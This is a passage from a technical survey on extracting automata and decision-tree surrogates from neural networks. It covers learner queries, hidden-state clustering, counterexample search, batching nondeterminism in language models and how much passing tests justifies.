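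Larger extracted models weren't always much more accurate. For a network that may have learned a nested language, a DFA with 200 states had an error rate of 0.12 per cent. One with 7,708 states still had an error rate of 0.075 per cent, although it correctly predicted every sequence that the competition gave participants.

The team could identify no structure in one network. The learner kept finding counterexamples, and larger models were no more accurate than smaller ones. Three other networks also had no exact finite model, but approximations with a limited number of states had error rates of at most 0.014 per cent. The method can therefore produce a good approximation of one network that has no finite model and nothing useful for another.

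In the other part of the competition, the networks' outputs were probabilities. The team used a mapper that divided the range of outputs into 10 to 200 intervals, with more intervals where outputs were common. The extracted models had between 55 and 1,412 states and predicted an average value for each interval. All had a mean squared error below one millionth. An error this small can be misleading if the probabilities themselves are tiny, as they often are for long sequences.

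The competition measured simplicity by running time and memory. A DFA with 1,000 states and ten inputs takes only 37 kilobytes, so even the model with 7,708 states counts as fairly simple by this standard. A person could not understand its diagram, though, since the card reader's model was already unreadable with 22 states.

### Inputs that the learner never sends

An extraction can also miss a network's mistakes because the learner assumes the answers to some queries. This happened in VPL*, a method for languages with nested structure that Benoît Barbot and colleagues published in 2021. VPL* represents sequences as trees that pair each opening bracket with a closing one. If a tree stands for a malformed sequence, the learner records "reject" without querying the network.

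This rule saves queries if the network rejects all malformed sequences. Da Silva and Yovine tested that assumption on a transformer trained to recognise balanced parentheses. The original VPL* search follows an RNN's hidden states, so it doesn't work on a transformer. They therefore built a version that uses random trees to search for counterexamples and needs only the network's outputs.

With the old rule in place, the learner produced a correct grammar for balanced parentheses using 136 membership queries. It skipped 78 malformed sequences, and when da Silva and Yovine sent these to the transformer separately, it accepted 33.

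They then changed the rule so that the learner asked the transformer about malformed sequences and used the answers. The transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 malformed sequences the learner tried, including 4,464 with too many closing parentheses and 5,071 with too many opening ones. The internal model grew from 2 to 53 states, but the grammar for well-formed sequences gave the same results as before on every sequence in the comparison sample.

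The grammar in both runs was right about well-formed inputs but didn't show that the transformer also accepted many malformed ones. An analyst who used it as a surrogate would have concluded that the network could tell balanced from unbalanced sequences. The high share of accepted sequences doesn't show how often the transformer makes this mistake in general, because the learner's queries are not a random sample.

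Da Silva and Yovine present this as work in progress, and only one of their experiments on a trained network was informative. Another transformer rejected every non-empty sequence they tried, so both versions of the learner produced the same one-state model. They also checked 15 artificial systems that reject all malformed sequences. The systems accepted none of the 24,228 malformed sequences tried, which suggests that the check doesn't produce false alarms.

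### Whether hidden states form useful groups

The hidden-state search works best if a network represents similar situations with hidden states that are close together and different situations with ones that are far apart. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,350 RNNs trained on 59 languages. They knew the automaton for each language, so they could label every hidden state with the automaton state it should correspond to.

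With these labels, a simple classifier could separate the hidden states perfectly in 91 per cent of the networks. This is good evidence that the hidden states encode the labelled groups and that simple boundaries can usually separate them. However, an analyst extracting a model from an unknown network has to find the groups without the labels.

Clustering without labels was less reliable. The *k-means* algorithm divides points into a chosen number of groups around their averages. When Muškardin and colleagues allowed eight times as many groups as the automaton had states, k-means separated the states perfectly in 58 per cent of the networks. It did worse with fewer groups. Another algorithm was almost always perfect, but it sometimes created about 1,500 groups from 2,500 hidden states. Groups of only one or two points are unlikely to mix different automaton states, but they do little to simplify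 the network.

The results also depended on the type of network and on how well it had learned its language. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications can't rely on clustering alone. Weiss and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it can split a group when the hypothesis reveals a conflict. But a badly placed boundary may prevent it from exploring the sequence that would reveal the conflict.

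### Searching inside or outside

Researchers disagree about whether access to the hidden states helps find counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues argue that random tests take too long when the hypothesis is already close to the network, and their experiments with parentheses and e-mail addresses support this. Muškardin argues that the structure of the hypothesis is a better guide than the hidden states, and that a poor partition of those states can hide counterexamples.

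These results are compatible, because the two comparisons used different black-box tests. Weiss and colleagues compared their hidden-state search with random sequences that ignore the hypothesis. Muškardin compared it with the randomised W-method, which found counterexamples to models that the hidden-state search had accepted. In these later experiments, the hidden-state search did not consistently outperform random tests either. On the Tomita grammars, PAC sampling produced a larger model than the hidden-state search in four cases and a smaller one in one.

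Muškardin's thesis uses model-guided tests to look for mistakes in the models from the hidden-state search, but it doesn't report the opposite experiment. The hidden-state search might also find mistakes in models that survive model-guided testing, especially mistakes many steps from any state in the hypothesis.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues offer newer support for searching inside the network. They replaced the support vector machine with a flat boundary halfway between the two conflicting hidden states, which is quicker to calculate. With a ten-second limit, their program extracted DFAs that matched 25 of 27 LSTMs and 23 of 27 GRUs on every test sequence. The networks were small, with 16 hidden units, and the test sequences were no longer than the maximum training length, which was 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets and 10 for larger ones.

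It is also unclear how much the hidden states contributed to this result. The program runs the network on every sequence in order of length, so directly comparing the network's output with the hypothesis would reveal any counterexample the program could find among those sequences. Testing every sequence of 1 to 15 symbols is feasible with two symbols, because there are only 65,534 of them, but with 28 symbols, the sequences of length seven alone would require more than 13 billion tests.

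One of the failures involved the language of sequences whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. The smallest DFA for this language has 32 states. When time ran out, the program had a 28-state model that agreed with the LSTM on only 68 per cent of the sequences, while the LSTM was right on 99 per cent.

In practice, the choice of method often depends on access to the network. A hidden-state search needs the network's internal values and, in the forms described here, a recurrent network. Tests that use only inputs and outputs also work on a transformer or on a service that returns only answers. An analyst with access to the hidden states can use both methods, because each checks its counterexamples on the network and so never gives the learner a false one. Muškardin's checks on the parentheses networks in effect combined the two. After the hidden-state search found no more counterexamples, the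 randomised W-method found another in 4.6 seconds.

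## Which lessons carry over to surrogates of neural networks

Automata learning has exposed real faults in card readers, TLS libraries and industrial controllers, which suggests analysing neural networks through extracted surrogates. Bollig, Leucker and Neider (2022), in *A Survey of Model Learning Techniques for Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider this promising because powerful verification methods already exist for automata and grammars. For the experience with software to support it, five premises have to hold for the network too:

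1. The same query always gets the same answer.
2. The network has few states that the hypothesis lacks.
3. The alphabet is small.
4. A counterexample reveals a state that belongs in the model.
5. Passing the tests justifies the intended use of the model.

This list is a reconstruction, since papers on extraction usually discuss only one or two of these premises.

### The same query, the same answer

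Networks usually meet this premise more easily than devices do. The team at Philips had to wait ten seconds after every input, while a network can process many sequences in one batch, and a program can reset it instantly.

Language models that generate text are an exception. They compute a score for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and a chat service normally picks a token at random, favouring those with high scores. The usual way to remove this randomness is *greedy decoding*, which always picks the token with the highest score.

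Even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, the numbers this format can represent are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers together and then adding 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small to change the result. The order of additions on a graphics processor can depend on how many requests it handles together, so other people's requests can change the answer when two tokens have almost equal scores.

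Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same sequences through a small language model both alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed the preferred token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 per cent), always where the two highest scores differed by less than 0.05. The token never changed when they ran a sequence alone twice or used 32-bit numbers.

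L* doesn't tolerate noise, as Weiss and colleagues point out, so even a few changed answers can seriously distort its hypothesis. At a rate of 0.19 per cent, 10,000 membership queries would return about 19 inconsistent answers. Each could add a state that the network doesn't have, so the size of the hypothesis would no longer be a reliable lower limit on the number of states in the network.

Longer outputs are much less stable. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, 53.8 per cent of the answers to school mathematics problems differed in at least one token between single runs and batches of 32. Yuan and colleagues tested a reasoning model on competition problems with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 but didn't vary with 32-bit numbers.

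Majority votes, which helped with TLS servers on the Internet, don't solve this problem. For a fixed batch size and sequence length, the calculation gives the same result every time, so repeating a query won't reveal that other conditions would change the answer. The experimenter has to fix the conditions or use 32-bit numbers. Checking one sequence length isn't enough either. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a model whose scores didn't depend on the batch size for sequences of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the gap between the two highest scores at more than half of the steps. A learner sends sequences of many lengths, so both situations could occur in one run.

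*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers of online services may replace a model without changing its name. If that happened during learning, the learner's table would mix answers from two different networks.

Queries to large networks can also take a lot of computation, so da Silva and Yovine raised both ε and δ from 0.005 to 0.05 for their transformer. By the PAC formula, this reduces the tests required at the first equivalence query from 1,199 to 74, but it makes the guarantee much weaker.

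### How many states the hypothesis lacks

Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, consider this premise unrealistic even for software. For protocols and controllers, the premise has some basis because engineers designed them around a few situations, such as "logged in" or "waiting for confirmation". Training a network rewards correct outputs but imposes no such structure, so the network may produce correct outputs with a hidden state that differs slightly after every input sequence.

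Any network on a real computer has finitely many states. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) cites a result that GRUs and some simple RNNs with finite precision are no more powerful than DFAs. But 50 hidden values of 16 bits each have 2⁸⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many for this limit to help a tester.

Marzouk and de la Higuera's results show that having the weights doesn't remove the difficulty. They study RNNs with unlimited precision that assign a number to each sequence. No algorithm can decide for every such network whether it is equivalent to a given weighted automaton. Restricting the comparison to a finite set of sequences makes the problem solvable, but it is still EXP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially. Even approximating the largest difference between the two models' outputs on such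 a set is NP-hard, and they say this result extends easily to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision.

These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much simpler. When Weiss and colleagues trained nine GRUs on random languages that need ten states, eight of the extracted DFAs had 10 or 11 states. The average accuracy in each group of three was at least 99.8 per cent at every length tested. The premise may be nearly true for some networks, but the analyst can't tell in advance which ones. Extracting a small model doesn't show that the network is one of them, because Muškardin's stronger tests found many more states in networks that had seemed to match small DFAs.

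A k-A-complete suite assumes instead that every state lies within k inputs of a familiar one. A network could satisfy this even with a very large number of states, but a network that really counts parentheses would not, because it has a new state for each level of nesting. If the familiar sequences reach depth eight, a suite for k = 2 covers states down to depth ten, and infinitely many lie deeper. Nobody has yet measured how often trained networks satisfy the assumption.

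### From a hundred inputs to a whole vocabulary

The card reader had four inputs, the printer controller 77 and the largest systems in the black-box checking experiments about 200. A language model may have 50,000, one for each token in its vocabulary. For a ten-state hypothesis and k = 1, the W-method needs 910 tests per suffix with ten inputs, but about 25 billion with 50,000. At a million tests per second, those 25 billion would take seven hours, and the tests for k = 2 would take 40 years. Learning takes less time than testing but is still slow, because the learner must place 50,000 transitions for each new state.

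Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that the number of possible inputs grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the input length. In the worst case, a black-box verifier that never makes a false claim has to query all of them. They conclude that practical verification needs a domain with more structure, such as one that an automaton or a logical formula can describe.

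Their own method also runs into the problem. They prove that an RNN can compute the attention mechanism of a one-layer transformer, and then approximate this RNN with a weighted automaton. The approximation uses a table with a row and a column for every sequence up to a chosen length. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of one, the table already has 2.5 billion entries, and the method needs another table of the same size for each token.

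Images and sensor readings are harder still, because they have infinitely many possible values. *Symbolic* automata handle this by putting conditions on transitions, such as "any temperature below 20". *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) describes a learner that keeps a finite set of example inputs and adds to it when an equivalence query exposes a difference. The paper proves that the algorithm terminates and that the number of equivalence queries grows at most linearly with the number of states, improving on an earlier quadratic limit. On a network, each of those queries would still require a search. The method also works best when a few simple conditions describe where the system's behaviour changes, which may not be true of an image classifier.

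A mapper could reduce a vocabulary to a few symbols, but this is harder to justify than for a bank card, where the exact value of a random number hardly matters. Suppose a mapper for a language model has the symbols "greeting", "question" and "insult". Two questions may get very different responses, which would make a deterministic network look random. If the mapper always sends the same question, the answers are consistent, but the learned model describes only that question. The learned model is still useful if the analyst presents it as a model of a few chosen sentences, not of the whole language model.

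### What a counterexample reveals

If the network answers consistently, each counterexample still proves that the hypothesis lacks a state. Weiss and colleagues rely on this when they say that every state in their extracted DFAs is justified by an actual input. But a compact model may not need a state found this way.

Suppose a network accepts a sequence of a's and b's if the number of a's is a multiple of three, but gives the wrong answer on one particular sequence of 20 symbols. A DFA for the rule alone needs three states. An exact DFA needs 21 more to track whether the input so far matches the beginning of that sequence. The three-state model differs from the network on only one of the 1,048,576 sequences of length 20. It is the better model for understanding the rule, but it leaves out the exception, which someone looking for the network's mistakes needs to find.

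Trained networks make isolated mistakes. Weiss and colleagues cite a network for writing numbers as words that made no errors on 22 million training examples or 2.2 million validation examples, but made a few on another 240,000, at a rate below one in 10,000. In their own experiments, long counterexamples often made the DFA much larger without helping it predict other sequences, so their program always returns the shortest one available. In the test with ten-state languages, for example, the DFA for the ninth GRU had reached 155 states when the 30-second limit ran out.

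Mistakes can also follow a pattern worth modelling. Da Silva and Yovine built an artificial system that accepts balanced sequences of parentheses, as well as balanced sequences with one extra closing parenthesis in front. Their learner tried 8,576 malformed sequences, and the system accepted 1,777. All of these had too many closing parentheses, which points towards the hidden rule. This suggests collecting counterexamples and looking for common features before deciding how large the model should be. An analyst could then keep a compact model for the regular behaviour and a separate list of confirmed exceptions.

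### What passing the tests justifies

The strongest results with software did not depend on a correct model, because the experimenters confirmed each fault on the real system. Surrogates of neural networks can be used in the same way, as the misclassified e-mail addresses show.

A surrogate used *in place of* the network has to meet a higher standard. Even if an analyst proves that an extracted DFA never accepts a forbidden kind of sequence, the network may still accept one wherever the two disagree. If random tests show with 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on at most 1 per cent of some distribution, then the network accepts forbidden sequences on at most 1 per cent of that distribution, with the same confidence. This guarantee still allows 10,000 violations in a million requests, and it does not cover requests chosen in a different way.

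Agarwal and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs are close to those of a weighted automaton, and say that if the test accepts, people can reason about the model through the automaton. They measure closeness by adding up the differences in probability over all output sequences. Suppose the network gives a harmful output with probability 0.005 and the automaton never does. This adds 0.005 to the total, and the automaton has to place that probability on other outputs, which adds another 0.005. A test with a tolerance of 0.01 could therefore accept an automaton that never gives a harmful output, even though the network gives one in 200 times.

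Software engineers also use models that nobody has proved correct, but mostly to find faults, compare versions or generate tests. When they needed assurance about a whole model, they looked for other evidence, as the Océ team did when it built a second model from the source code. A neural network has no equivalent of that source code, because nobody wrote its weights as a design that a program could translate into a small state machine.

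### Which practices to keep

The table sorts software testers' practices by how well they suit neural networks. The last column separates what researchers have argued or demonstrated from what is only an inference.

| Practice | With a neural network | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replay every finding on the original | Unchanged | Weiss and colleagues do this for every counterexample |
| Use the model to generate tests | Unchanged | Muškardin demonstrated it |
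| Report the tests and their assumption with the fidelity | Unchanged | Inference from how much results vary with the test method |
| Budget for testing separately from learning | Unchanged | Inference from experiments on software and networks |
| Put a mapper in front of the system | Needs adapting | Shown for numerical outputs, inferred for language |
| Define a fault domain | Needs adapting | Agarwal and colleagues argue for structured domains |
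| Claim completeness up to k extra states | Fails as assurance | Inference from the lack of a usable limit on states |

A fidelity of 99.9 per cent means little without the test conditions. A more useful report would state, for example, that the model agreed with the network on 9,990 of 10,000 random sequences of up to 15 symbols, and that 5,000 tests from the randomised W-method found no counterexample. It would add that the network ran with 32-bit numbers and a fixed batch size. A reader could then see that nobody had tested longer sequences.

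The extraction of the e-mail classifier ran out of time before its last hypothesis was tested. If the analyst reserves part of the budget for a final check, even an unfinished extraction ends with a measured error rate.

An extracted model can also supply tests for the next version of a network, much as the group in Dortmund used learned models for regression testing. After the network is retrained, the tester runs input sequences derived from the extracted model on both the old and new versions. Any difference in their outputs shows a change in behaviour, whether or not the extracted model was correct.

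The fault domain can be defined by limiting inputs instead of states. Suppose an analyst only cares about conversations of up to four messages, each chosen from 20 fixed sentences. There are 168,420 such conversations, few enough to test them all on many networks. If the surrogate and the network agreed on every one, this would prove the surrogate correct for this domain without any assumption about hidden states, provided the network's answers are repeatable. The proof would not cover longer conversations or other sentences.

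The guarantee of completeness up to k states still holds, but a hypothesis that passes the test suite could be missing more than k states. This may seem unlikely for a bank card, but an analyst should expect it for a trained network, so passing a suite for k = 2 provides very little assurance. The suite may still be a good source of counterexamples.

### Decision trees from queries

Many classifiers don't read sequences. A network that predicts heart disease from a patient's record, for example, gives one answer to each input, so its surrogate needs no states. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries such a network to build a *decision tree*. Each inner node of the tree tests the input, and each leaf assigns a class.

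An ordinary tree-building program has only the training examples, and few of them reach the lower branches. TREPAN can ask the network about as many new inputs as it needs. It works as follows:

1. It asks the network to classify the training examples and starts with a single leaf.
2. It chooses the leaf where further questions could improve fidelity most. The score is the share of inputs that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those that the leaf gets wrong.
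3. It generates inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the way to this leaf, until it has at least 1,000 examples there, and uses the network's answers to choose a question. The question may have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
4. For each new leaf, it queries the network until it is confident that nearly all inputs there belong to one class, or finds that they don't. In the second case, the leaf can be split further.
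5. It stops when no leaf needs splitting or the tree has 15 inner nodes.

The check in step 4 resembles a small PAC test for each leaf. Craven and Shavlik set both the error and the risk to 5 per cent. If all answers agree, 59 random queries are enough to meet both limits.

They tested TREPAN on four data sets and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that builds trees from training examples alone. All figures are percentages of examples held back for testing:

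| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also small, with 9 to 12 inner nodes on average, while C4.5's tree for protein-coding DNA had 155.

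Fidelity can mislead, as the figures for promoters (sites where the copying of a gene begins) show. The tree agreed with the correct answers more often than with the network it was meant to describe. When a tree and a network disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The two disagreed on 14.3 per cent of the examples, and the network was right 3 percentage points more often, so the tree was right where the network was wrong on about 5.7 per cent. Since the network was wrong on 9.4 per cent, the tree failed to reproduce about 60 per cent of its mistakes. The same calculation gives about 17 per cent for the votes. Leaving out these mistakes makes the tree better for predicting promoters but worse for auditing the network.

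TREPAN's scoring rule also favours common inputs. A leaf that receives 40 per cent of inputs and gets a tenth of them wrong scores 0.04, while one that receives one input in 1,000 can score at most 0.001, even if it gets every one wrong. With a limit of 15 questions, the tree may never describe what the network does on those rare inputs.

The distribution of queries raises the same questions as it does for automata. TREPAN draws a value for each feature separately, according to that feature's frequencies in the training data. If the features included age and blood pressure, it could combine a young patient's age with a blood pressure common only among the old. The network's answers on such records may influence the tree even if no such patient exists. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real examples, which is an independent check, but the heart-disease data contained only 303 patients.

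Replaying findings, reporting the test distribution and reserving a separate test budget therefore also apply to trees. Completeness up to k states has no direct counterpart, because a tree has no states to count. Model-guided testing could carry over as a form of mutation-based testing, in which a tester shifts each threshold in the tree slightly and queries the network on inputs where the original and altered trees disagree. Craven and Shavlik did not try this.

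### What a network offers that a card reader does not

An analyst who has the network's files can do more than send inputs. A program can save an RNN's hidden state and return to it later, whereas the Lego robot had to repeat every key press. To try 30 suffixes after the same 1,000 symbols, the program processes those symbols only once. The analyst can also use the hidden states to guide the search for counterexamples, as Weiss and colleagues do, although dividing those states poorly can hide mistakes.

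A network's scores are another source of information because they show when two answers were nearly tied, whereas a card reader returns only a cryptogram or an error. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's main experiment, every changed token came from the 4.3 per cent of steps with the smallest gap between scores, so a learner could accept most answers and repeat only the close ones with 32-bit numbers. Close scores might also be a good place to look for counterexamples, since the network's decision changes nearby. Both suggestions for automata learning are inferences.

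*Gradients* show how much each small change in the input would raise or lower a score. For an image classifier, a tester could start from an image on which the network and the surrogate agree, follow the gradient until the network changes its answer, and check whether the surrogate's answer changes too. This is harder with text because a small change to the numbers that represent a token rarely produces another token, so the tester would have to switch to a nearby real token and run the network again. Weiss and colleagues, Muškardin, and da Silva and Yovine all searched without gradients, so their experiments don't show how much gradients would help.

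Training data can supply realistic inputs, and TREPAN depends on it for them. But a network has usually learned to answer its training examples correctly, as the e-mail classifier had, so they are unlikely to reveal its mistakes. Weiss and colleagues also tried to extract a model of this classifier by clustering the hidden states that training examples produced. With up to 100 clusters, the resulting automaton rejected every sequence, including valid addresses.
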